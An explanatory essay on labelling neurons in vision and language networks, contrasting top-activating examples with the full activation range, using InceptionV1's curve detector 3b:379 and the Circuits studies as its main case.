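# Top-activating examples versus the full activation range when labelling a neuron

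## What is a neuron's activation range, and what does a label claim?

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, often give a neuron a label, which is a short description of what it responds to, such as "curve detector" or "dog head". To choose a label, they usually run the network over a large dataset, collect the ten or so inputs that produce the neuron's highest activations, and describe what those inputs have in common.

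A neuron's top-activating examples are the inputs that produce its highest activations, and they make up a tiny share of the inputs that activate it. Many others produce weak or middling values. The neuron's activation range covers all the values it takes over a dataset, from the minimum, which can be strongly negative in some networks, to the maximum. A label that fits the top of the range may not fit lower values, and how much that matters depends on what whoever wrote it meant by it.

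### Neurons in an image network

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. It was trained on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and people assigned each one to a category by hand (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The training data has no labels for curves or fur texture, so a label like "curve detector" is always added afterwards by a researcher.

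The network is convolutional. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the previous layer's output and computes one number at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel. Layer mixed3b, for instance, outputs 480 channels of 28 by 28 positions, so each channel has 784 numbers per image. All 784 come from the same weights and differ only in the patch of the image they depend on, called the receptive field. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because each position draws on several neighbouring positions in the layer below.

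Some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, as Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*, and others use it to mean one position within the channel. When discussing activations, it helps to define a neuron strictly as one channel read at one position, which outputs one number. A label still belongs to the channel, because the weights are the same at every position. The notation also refers to channels. For example, the curve detector 3b:379 is unit 379 of layer mixed3b. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 such units, according to Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits series about them.

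### Pre-activation and ReLU

A neuron's output takes two steps to compute. The first is a weighted sum of the numbers x from the previous layer, plus a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This value z is the pre-activation, and it can be positive or negative. An activation function then turns it into the activation, a. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a = max(0, z).

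Feucht and Bau give a toy example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and no bias term. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a pre-activation of 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a pre-activation of −3.018 and outputs zero, as it would if its pre-activation were −0.01. Later layers receive only the activation, so −3.018 and −0.01 have the same effect on them, but a researcher who reads the pre-activation can tell a neuron that almost fired from one that the input strongly suppressed.

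### Neurons in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each one. Its neurons sit in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) write the simplest kind of MLP layer as a sum over its neurons. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. It takes the dot product of kᵢ with the token's vector x, applies the activation function σ, and adds σ(kᵢ·x)vᵢ to the layer's output. The neuron's activation is the number σ(kᵢ·x), which determines how much of vᵢ is added. The neuron has one activation for each token in a text, just as a neuron in InceptionV1 has one for each position in an image. A top-activating example is therefore a passage of text with the relevant token marked.

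Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that the habit of defining a neuron by its high positive values dates from ReLU networks, where negative values have no effect. Many newer language models instead use a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU, which lets some negative output through. For example, SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03.

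Many of the same models also have gated MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers takes two dot products with the token's vector, passes one of them (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. "The activation" can therefore mean either the gate value after SiLU or the product. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate value after SiLU. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the product, which enters the layer's final projection. The choice changes the shape of the range. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the gate value can be large only when it is positive. The product can be as far below zero as above it, so its strongest activations can lie at both ends of the range.

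### What the distribution looks like

A histogram of a ReLU neuron's activations on every input in a dataset usually has a tall spike at zero, many weak values just above it, and a long thin tail of strong ones. Li and colleagues report that in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, on average about 3% of the activations in the MLP layers are above zero. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons are active on fewer than a tenth of tokens, though every one of them is active sometimes.

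Top-activating examples come from the far end of that tail. The 1.2 million training images give a single mixed3b channel about 940 million activations, at 784 per image, so ten examples are about one in every 94 million. It is still reasonable to start with those ten. If the neuron responds to some pattern, the pattern should be clearest where the response is strongest, and ten images fit on a screen.

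Feature visualization, the other common source of labels, also shows the high end of the range. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation of the chosen neuron or channel, changes the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the result as generally "just one extremely positive example", or with some ingenuity a very negative one as well. Researchers can add a term that rewards variety to get several different images, but the program still pushes each of them towards a high activation. A dataset has the advantage of containing inputs at every activation strength, but researchers lose that advantage when they keep only the top ten.

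### Two meanings of "the top 10%"

Anyone who wants to examine activations below the top examples has to divide the range into bands. One method ranks the inputs by activation and cuts the ranking at percentiles, so that each band holds the same number of inputs. Another divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals, but the number of inputs then differs enormously between bands.

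An invented neuron, run on a million inputs, outputs zero on 900,000 of them. On the other 100,000, its activation averages 1 and peaks at 12, and the number of inputs falls off exponentially as the activation rises. For this neuron, "the top 10%" could mean any of the following.

| Meaning of "the top 10%" | Lowest activation included | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The highest tenth of all inputs | just above 0 | 100,000 |
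| The highest tenth of the inputs on which the neuron fires | 2.3 | 10,000 |
| Activations above 90% of the maximum | 10.8 | about 2 |

A researcher who samples from all 10,000 inputs will mostly see weak firing, since about four in five produce activations below a third of the maximum. A researcher who samples only from the upper half of the range, above 6, has about 250 inputs to choose from. The two could describe the neuron quite differently even if both report accurately what they saw.

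Another weakness of using fractions of the maximum is that the maximum comes from a single input. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the invented neuron's expected maximum would rise from about 12 to about 14. Every band would shift with it, while the percentile cut-offs would hardly move. But percentile bands put nearly all the strong activations in the last band, which hides the differences between them.

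EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has drawn examples from deciles of the activation distribution, while the AI company Anthropic has shown examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. Both were working with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sparse combination of learned features. Researchers label these features much as they label neurons. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, suggests a simple fix for evenly spaced intervals, which is to print the share of activations that fall in each interval next to it.

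### What "curve detector" may claim

"Curve" has to be defined before anyone can test the label "curve detector". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for units that respond to a curved line or boundary in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels in mixed3b. It excludes units for circles and spirals, although those shapes contain curves. Even with this definition, people can use the label to make several different claims.

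The most modest claim a "curve" label can make is that strong firing reliably means a curve is present. If the top ten examples all show a curve at the same angle, they are good evidence for this claim at activations as high as the lowest of the ten, at least for inputs like those in the dataset. How far down the range the claim holds is a guess until someone checks examples with lower activations.

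A bolder claim runs the other way: curves reliably cause firing. Top examples cannot test it, because a curve that left the neuron silent could never appear among them. The test has to begin with the curves. A researcher collects them without looking at the neuron, or draws them in many orientations and degrees of bend, and then records the activation on each. Suppose that among a million image patches 5,000 contain a clear curve at the right angle, and that the neuron fires strongly on 500 patches, all of them from those 5,000. Strong firing then means a curve every time, yet nine curves in ten fail to produce it. (Precision and recall are the standard scores for these two quantities.)

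The label may also mean that weak activations indicate curves or something close to them. If the same neuron fires weakly on another 99,500 patches, more than 95% of that weak firing happens where there is no clear curve, even if all the remaining 4,500 curves are among those patches. The label can still hold if the patches without a clear curve show flattened arcs and curves at slightly the wrong angle, because the neuron is then a graded detector whose output falls as the match gets worse. If they show lettering, grass and dogs' ears instead, the neuron probably does something besides detecting curves, though its ten top examples would look the same as in the first case.

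A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues report that unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The label also implies that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. Ten pictures of bicycle wheels share a curved rim, but they also share spokes and tyres, and the activation is one number for the whole receptive field, so it doesn't show which part produced it. Feature visualization is stronger evidence. Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. That shows a curve is enough to make the neuron fire strongly, but other patterns might do so too, and the weak firing on ordinary photographs might have a different cause.

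*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a good interpretation of a unit describes both when the unit is active, on varied data that may include artificial inputs, and how changing its value affects later layers. It also requires the two descriptions to agree. Top-activating examples don't show the effect on later layers, because they record only the inputs and how strongly the neuron responded.

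## How did the neurons of InceptionV1 get their labels?

Researchers were already naming units after the image patches that activated them most strongly before InceptionV1 existed. The Circuits series in Distill, which went through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, kept this practice and added other kinds of evidence. The amount of added evidence varied a lot between neurons.

### Image patches in 2013 and 2014

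Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer classifier on ImageNet and randomly selected channels from layers 2 to 5. For each channel, they found the nine highest activations in the validation photographs and printed the corresponding patches. They wanted more than one because a single patch can't show how much the pattern may vary. A single top patch is also unstable. During training, the image changed abruptly whenever a different photograph produced the channel's strongest activation.

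Beside each patch they printed a second picture showing roughly which parts of the patch produced the activation. To make it, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and worked back to the pixels one layer at a time, using the same filters in reverse. This method is an early form of attribution. In one layer 5 channel, the nine patches appear to have little in common, but the second pictures show that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. Someone with only the patches would probably have named a foreground object or left the channel unlabelled.

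They also slid a grey square across some test photographs and recorded the activity of the most active layer 5 channel. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region in the second picture, so that region was driving the channel, at least in those photographs.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a set procedure to name units. They compared two networks with the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of places such as bedrooms and art galleries. To find which part of a photograph affected a unit's activation, they made about 5,000 copies of the photograph, each with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels covered, and measured how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of the places network, the region that affected the activation was about 72 pixels across on average, while the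 unit's theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels across. Most of a raw crop of the receptive field therefore has little to do with the activation.

Zhou and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, cropped to the relevant region. The worker named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. Each unit's score was the percentage of its images that fitted the name. Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

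That score measures agreement among the strongest examples only. The same 60 images were used to name a unit and to test the name, and weaker images did not count. A unit could pass even if 14 of its top 60 images did not fit the name. About 40% of units fell below the threshold even on their strongest images. The task also included images with strongly negative scores, three at a time, but only to catch careless workers who failed to mark them as not fitting.

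### Optimised images beside photographs

*Feature Visualization* compared the two main sources of labels for InceptionV1, which are images optimised to activate a unit and photographs that activate it. It argued that the optimised images separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In layer mixed4a, for example, the photographs for unit 4a:6 suggest baseballs, but the optimised image suggests stripes. The choice is between animal faces and snouts for 4a:240, clouds and fluffiness for 4a:453, and buildings and sky for 4a:492.

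The optimised image also has problems. If a program only adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, it produces mostly fine-grained noise that never occurs in photographs. To get a readable picture, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, and represented it in a way that slows the growth of fine patterns. They describe a trade-off in which fewer constraints mean fewer misleading correlations but also a weaker connection to how the network behaves on real images.

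*Feature Visualization* did show weak and negative examples for one unit, 4a:492. The figure has photographs at the minimum activation, slightly below zero, slightly above zero and at the maximum, with an optimised image for each end. It covers only that unit and skips the moderately strong activations between "slightly positive" and the maximum. The article doesn't count how many photographs at each level fit a label, so the figure illustrates a method but doesn't test it.

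The article's main remedy for a one-sided picture was the diversity term. Its authors worried that an optimised image could be perfectly genuine and still show only one facet of what a neuron responds to. So they optimised several images at once and penalised them for resembling each other. For each image a, they calculated a matrix Gₐ that records which channels of the layer tend to fire at the same positions. Researchers in artistic style transfer use the same matrix as a summary of an image's style. The diversity term is

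C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each flattened into a list of numbers. The program raises C and the unit's activation together.

The ordinary optimised image for unit 4a:143 has two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, so "dog head" would have been too narrow a label. The researchers revised their guess to fur texture and checked it against photographs. They found that the unit also activates on a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

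The diversity term can also add things that don't belong, such as stray eyes, because it rewards any difference between images. It can blur distinctions that photographs preserve. For example, unit 5a:9 responds to several sorts of ball, but the diverse images don't separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. There is also still no reason for a pattern that can only produce weak firing to appear.

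### What a labeller saw in Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI, where several of the Circuits authors worked, released Microscope, a website with visualizations of the units in InceptionV1 and several other vision networks. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) says that for a given unit, users could view an optimised image, pieces of training photographs that produced the largest activations, and plots of how strongly the unit reacted to artificial test patterns. InfoQ (2020) lists the same three kinds of evidence.

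The plots could include weak responses, but only to artificial patterns. The photographs came from the top of the activation range, so someone using the site to name a unit could see the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly, but not those that activated it weakly or moderately.

OpenAI said that Microscope cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that this speed had been essential in finding some unexpected features. Every unit also had its own link, so other people could check claims about it. In OpenAI's example, a researcher speculates that 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. A colleague could open all three pages to check. This makes it easy to dispute a label, although the colleague sees the same strongly activating examples that suggested it.

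### From single labels to families

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", another Circuits article, published in 2020, covers the network's first five layers, which contain 1,056 of its roughly 10,000 neurons. It grew out of Chris Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron. The article sorts the neurons into families, meaning sets of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one shape in different orientations. It bases this work on feature visualizations, dataset examples, and each neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons.

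Some families are large. In the first layer, 85% of the filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the overview. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer, conv2d2. Other families are small enough to study neuron by neuron. Mixed3b has ten curve detectors, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth or blurred texture on the other.

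A family gives some evidence for its members' labels. If ten neurons with the same apparent job cover ten different orientations, it is less likely that any one of them was named for a chance resemblance among its top photographs. But this only helps if the family is real. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls its families ad hoc and human-defined. It suggests that some are real, while many others are categories of convenience or low-confidence groupings. It also asks whether the scheme might be helpful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

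Some neurons were also the subject of entire articles, while many others received only a few minutes of inspection. The published taxonomy lists both together, so readers can't assume that every neuron in a named family has passed the same tests as its best-known members. The researchers gave a similar warning about the small pictures they used to stand for neurons. They treated a feature visualization like a variable name in a computer program. It was easier to remember than a number, but they didn't intend it to capture everything the neuron does.

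Some of the names also describe a neuron's strongest stimulus better than its use in later layers. Mixed3a, for example, has triangle detectors, which combine earlier line detectors. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports that later layers often seem to use them just as detectors of several edges, or together with many other units to find convex boundaries.

Many units in mixed3b had no simple label. Some seemed to be starting to detect particular animal body parts but still responded to many other things. Automatic labelling did not reliably solve this problem. Network Dissection, a method that matches units to a fixed list of visual concepts, associated 3b:372 most closely with cats, but the authors thought it detected whiskers that point left.

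### The evidence listed in Zoom In

Zoom In, the 2020 essay that opened the Circuits series, gives the fullest account of what evidence should support a label. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, and present them as a toolkit that researchers could use on other neurons.

| Evidence | What the researchers did for curve detectors | Does it go beyond the top examples? |
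|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised images and got curves reliably | It adds a causal link, but only at high activations |
| Dataset examples | Compared photographs that cause strong firing with ones that cause moderate firing | Yes, down to moderate firing |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of many orientations and curvatures, along with straight lines and sharp corners | Yes, including drawings that should not cause strong firing |
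| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next one started | Yes, from firing down to silence |
| Implementation | Read from the weights how earlier neurons excite or inhibit the detector | Yes, since the weights are the same for every input |
| Use | Checked which later neurons depend on the detector | Yes, it concerns the effect on later layers |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand to build a curve detector and compared it with the original | Yes, it tests the whole explanation |

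Photographs that made the curve detectors fire moderately generally showed less perfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle, which is the graded pattern one would hope for. Seeing this pattern requires a wider range of photographs than the term "dataset examples" always covers. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the term refers to the crops on which a neuron activates most. Two labels can therefore both rest on "feature visualization and dataset examples" when only one has been checked at moderate activations.

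Strong examples alone can still correct a label. The high-low frequency detectors often fire at the edge of an object, so "boundary detector" would be a reasonable first guess. Their top crops include sharp foreground objects against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also include the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. Only the change in texture appeared in every crop.

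The last three arguments in the table depend on circuits, the connections between neurons. For the implementation argument, Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from earlier curve detectors to later ones. Where the orientations match, the positive weights form a curve, so an early detector excites the later one at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers saw no sign in the weights of a second, unrelated cause of firing, but said they did not understand many of the smaller weights, which could produce a weak secondary response.

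Even together, the seven arguments leave some room for error. Olah and colleagues accept that a curve detector might still fire for another kind of stimulus if that stimulus is rare or has a weaker effect. They also note that some of the tests become laborious for more abstract neurons. A computer can easily draw thousands of curves, but varying the angle of a dog's head requires a 3D model of a dog. The circuit arguments remain practical in deeper layers, but without them a label there is more likely to rest on an optimised image and some photographs.

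### A mixed neuron that is visible at the top

Top-activating examples can reveal that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. When researchers ran the diversity term on 4e:55 in 2017, they got cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these don't share some subtle property, because the visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars as separate patterns. This was enough to rule out the label "cat detector" without examining weak activations.

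The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d, and recommends checking the diverse images and the photographs for each one. How well this works depends on how strong and how common the second response is. If half of a neuron's strongest activations come from cats and half from cars, ten top examples will almost certainly include both. If only one in ten comes from a car, there is about a 35% chance that all ten examples show cats. If cars never produce more than half the maximum activation, they probably won't appear in any list of top examples of reasonable length.

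Olah and colleagues suggested that mixed neurons like 4e:55 come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay proposing this, withdrew the explanation for InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata now blames ordinary learning failures in the network's deeper layers, which weak interpretability tools made look worse, and reports that with later architectural improvements 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, neurons like 4e:55 are weaker evidence about networks in general than many researchers thought, but "cat detector" is still no better as a label for 4e:55.

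### Curve or cup: 4a:406

The dataset examples for 4a:406 changed its label in a different way. Circuits compared curve detectors across layers by measuring each neuron's response to curves at every orientation. 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which Circuits describes as confusing. One possible explanation was that the neuron was polysemantic.

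Then they looked at the photographs, which showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A cup's circular rim looks like an ellipse from an angle, and an ellipse contains curves in several orientations, so the odd extra responses could all be responses to a single shape. They decided that 4a:406 was better viewed as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. This fits its position in the network, since mixed4a is the first layer in which they found 3D geometry.

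Here the photographs corrected a wrong label suggested by the artificial curves. The drawings varied only the properties the researchers had thought of, and a tilted rim was not among them. But the photographs don't settle exactly what the new label should be, because "cup", "rim" and "tilted circle" all fit pictures of cups and pans. Testing the neuron on a plain ellipse, or on tilted circles on objects that aren't dishes, could separate these labels.

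The paper acknowledged that choosing a label is partly a matter of judgement, and gave 4a:406 as an example of how interpretability can be subjective. People usually put abstract shapes and everyday objects in different categories. According to the paper, most of the network's layers keep to one or the other, but shapes turn into objects in mixed4a, so whoever labels a neuron there has to decide which vocabulary to use. More examples would narrow the options, but the labeller would still have to choose.

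### The case for labelling at a glance

The Circuits researchers defended the quick method even after carrying out a slow one. They argued that a researcher can usually understand the main function of a neuron family at a glance, using a feature visualization to see what causes firing and dataset examples to see what the neurons respond to in practice. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, because an optimised image may be unlike anything in real photographs, and the photographs may contain things that did not cause the firing. Their best evidence was the curve family, whose basics they had understood at first sight. The detailed experiments that followed added a great deal but did not overturn the label.

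The number of neurons is also a strong reason to label them from their top-activating examples. At five minutes each, 10,000 neurons take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. At the pace of the curve study, which took months for ten neurons, they would take well over a century. By mid-2020 the researchers thought they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well, which would have been impossible without a fast way to form a first opinion of each.

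I would put less weight on the curve family as proof than they did, because curves are among the easiest things in the network to recognise and draw.

The boundary detectors in mixed3b look at first like more edge or curve detectors, in both their visualizations and their photographs. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" classes them separately because they combine several cues, including changes of colour and texture, and mostly respond the same way whichever side of the boundary each cue is on.

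The authors also limited their claim to a neuron's main function. A label can describe that function correctly but explain little of the neuron's weak firing, which is far more common. They had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They sorted more than 800 images by hand, the most laborious part of the work, for only one neuron, 3b:379.

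## What did the curve-detector study find below the strongest activations?

The Circuits researchers used the 800 images in a June 2020 Distill study of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. They chose curves as a test case for a wider disagreement over whether neurons in image networks track properties a person could name. Most of the field already accepted that the first convolutional layer often contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Mixed3b is also close enough to the input that a researcher can trace every chain of connections back to the pixels.

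The researchers thought it was easy to show that a curve is reliably present when one of these neurons fires strongly. They expected more dispute over their broader claims that the curve itself causes the firing, that each neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, and that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. They also claimed that the neurons have no meaningful second function, a property they called purity.

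Feature visualization showed no evidence of a second function, since every image the researchers optimised for a curve detector contained curves, even when they added the diversity term. But they worried that the neuron might behave completely differently at ordinary activations, or respond weakly both to messy curves and to some unrelated pattern. Either would contradict what people tend to assume, which is that a neuron fires less and less as an input looks less like its optimised image. To check, the researchers looked at how the curve detector 3b:379 responds to photographs across its whole activation range.

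### How often 3b:379 fires

"Curve Detectors" first plots the neuron's pre-activations over the dataset, which also show how close it came to firing when it was silent. The mean was about −200 (the scale is arbitrary), and the neuron fired in 11% of cases, or at about 86 of the 784 positions in an average photograph.

Above zero, the distribution had an exponential tail. Such a tail appears as a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, because each fixed step up in activation reduces the number of cases by the same factor. Very strong activations are more common in an exponential tail than in a bell curve, but weak ones still far outnumber them.

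### What the images show at each level

The researchers then sampled images at random from different levels of activation and arranged them in order, in a grid they called a quilt. Each image was a photograph cropped to the size of the neuron's receptive field.

At the top of the range, the crops contained curves much like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Crops that produced weak positive activations contained flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Around zero, most crops contained straight lines or no arc at all, though a few had curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative pre-activations came from curves more than 45 degrees off. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) later confirmed in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the two ends of 3b:379's range show curves of opposing orientation.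 They also found crops that strongly excite and strongly inhibit the neuron at the same time.

One would expect this pattern from a graded detector, but the quilt doesn't show which part of a crop the neuron responded to.

### The clock problem

Many of the crops that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks. Someone who saw only those crops could reasonably have called the neuron a clock detector.

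The researchers used attribution to find what made the neuron fire. Its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, mixed3a, so each earlier neuron contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose three earlier neurons have activations of 50, 20 and 80, and weights into 3b:379 of 2, −3 and 0.1. They contribute 100, −60 and 8. The third neuron has the highest activation but hardly any effect, while the second has the lowest activation and strongly inhibits 3b:379.

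Several hundred such numbers, at several positions each, are hard to read, so the researchers turned them into a picture. They took the absolute value of each contribution, to keep the inhibiting neurons as well as the exciting ones, and optimised an image to activate the mixed3a neurons in those proportions. The result is a grey, partly transparent drawing of what influenced 3b:379 on that crop. The drawings for the dataset images showed curves, so the researchers concluded that the curves in the photographs were causing the neuron to fire and that they had not been misled by a spurious correlation, such as the one with clocks.

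For strong activations this is convincing, because anyone can compare the drawing with a visible curve in the photograph. It is weaker evidence where nobody can see a curve, because the drawing shows what the contributing mixed3a neurons respond to best, which may differ from what activated them in that photograph. For example, if an earlier curve detector fires weakly on a patch of fur, the drawing may still contain a curve.

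### Sorting 800 images without seeing the activations

Viewers of the quilt had to judge what each crop showed while seeing how strongly it activated the neuron. Cammarata, one of the study's authors, therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The researchers had divided the activation range into bins 100 units wide and drawn a fixed number of images at random from each bin. In a plain random sample of 800, the neuron would have fired on only about 88 images, and nearly always weakly.

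Cammarata used four classes:

- **Curve:** a curve close to the orientation in the feature visualization, running across most of the width of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, having an angle that breaks the arc, or being slightly off in orientation.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
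- **Unrelated:** no curve.

The researchers then plotted the share of each class at each activation level. The classes separated cleanly, in the same order as in the quilt. However, many images that made the neuron fire fit neither of the first two classes. When the researchers drew the attribution for these images, many of the drawings contained subtle curves.

Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images of curves, afterimages made it difficult to tell a faint curve from an illusion. The researchers suggested that 3b:379 was in this respect a "superhuman curve detector". They may be right, but their evidence is the attribution drawings, which are least reliable on these images.

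Hiding the activations was an important precaution. It stopped Cammarata from calling a doubtful image a curve just because the neuron had fired strongly on it. But Cammarata still knew the hypothesis and had a stake in the result. The "imperfect curve" class also requires a lot of judgement, since curves flatten gradually into straight lines. Cammarata did all the sorting, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which applied the method to neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, didn't provide one either, because Cammarata labelled those images too, more than 1,500 of them.

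### Why there is no precision-recall curve

The plot of class shares gives every bin equal weight, although some bins represent thousands of times as many cases as others. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the class shares at each activation level by how often that level occurs in ImageNet. In the reweighted plot, strong activations were too rare to see, and most of the images classed as curves appeared to be ones on which the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

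At face value, this means the neuron misses most curves. The researchers thought the effect came at least partly from labelling errors, combined with the rarity of clear curves in photographs.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a neuron is tested on a million image patches and fires on 110,000 of them. Its activations have an exponential tail with a mean of 100, so 741 patches exceed 500. Suppose also that those 741 patches all show a clear curve, no other patch does, and a labeller mistakes only 1% of the 890,000 silent patches for curves. That adds 8,900 false curves. The neuron's measured recall, the share of labelled curves that it detects, is then under 8%, even though it fires strongly on every real curve.

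For this reason the researchers didn't publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's performance. An appendix to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* makes the more general point that plots of class shares by activation show a neuron's precision but not its recall. It suggests collecting examples of a category first and then measuring the neuron's response to them. For one CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump, that paper's researchers searched the web for photographs of particular people giving speeches and recorded the neuron's activations for each person.

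The decision not to publish a recall figure for 3b:379 seems right, but it leaves some uncertainty. Some of the curves in the silent range may be mistakes and others may be genuine curves that the neuron missed, and the number of each can't be determined from the photographs.

### Weighting each activation by its size

The researchers also questioned whether counting cases was the right way to describe a neuron at all. A neuron is silent most of the time, and when it barely fires it may have little effect on the rest of the network. They proposed weighting each activation by its size. If p(x) is the probability density at activation x, the weighted value is

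x · p(x).

The product x · p(x) is the part of the neuron's average output that comes from activations of size x. Adding up these products over all activation sizes gives the full average, or expected value. Activations of zero add nothing to it, and one activation of 500 adds as much as a hundred activations of 5.

On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers considered this consistent with the label "curve detector" and attributed the rest to labelling errors or to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

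The invented neuron shows what the weighting does to different parts of the range. In an exponential tail with a mean of 100, the share of firings above a threshold t is exp(−t/100). The activations above t average t + 100, because the part of the tail beyond any point has the same shape as the whole. Multiplying the share by this average, and dividing by the overall mean of 100, gives the share of total activation above t:

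exp(−t/100) × (1 + t/100).

| Activation | Patches | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 69,533 | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| 100 to 300 | 34,990 | 31.8% | 53.7% |
| 300 to 500 | 4,735 | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Above 500 | 741 | 0.67% | 4.0% |
| Top ten only (above about 930) | 10 | 0.009% | 0.09% |

Weighting gives the 741 strongest patches six times the share they have in a plain count, but that is still only 4.0% of the total. More than half of the total comes from activations between one and three times the mean, which would not appear in any list of top examples. The top ten provide 0.09%, and that share shrinks as the dataset grows. With the same exponential shape and firing rate, the top ten of the 940 million positions in the ImageNet training set would provide about 0.0002%.

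The choice of measure can also change how well a label seems to fit. If curves make up 95% of this neuron's firings above 300, 70% of those between 100 and 300, and 20% of those below 100, the label fits 40% of the firings but 62% of the total activation. Both figures are correct, but the second gives weak firings less weight, so a researcher who reports only one is making a judgment about how much weak firing matters.

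Bricken and colleagues later made the same kind of plot for a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 25% of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it above 5. Most of the total activation came from Arabic text. Their job was easier than Cammarata's because a program can recognise Arabic from its character codes, so nobody had to sort examples by eye.

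The weighting assumes that an activation's effect on the network is proportional to its size. The researchers called this an approximation that probably undervalued strong activations. They gave the example of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a channel. InceptionV1 applies max pooling directly after mixed3b, so a weak activation beside a strong one may never reach the next layer. This is a good reason to call the 55% figure conservative, though only ablation can measure how much each part of the range affects the output.

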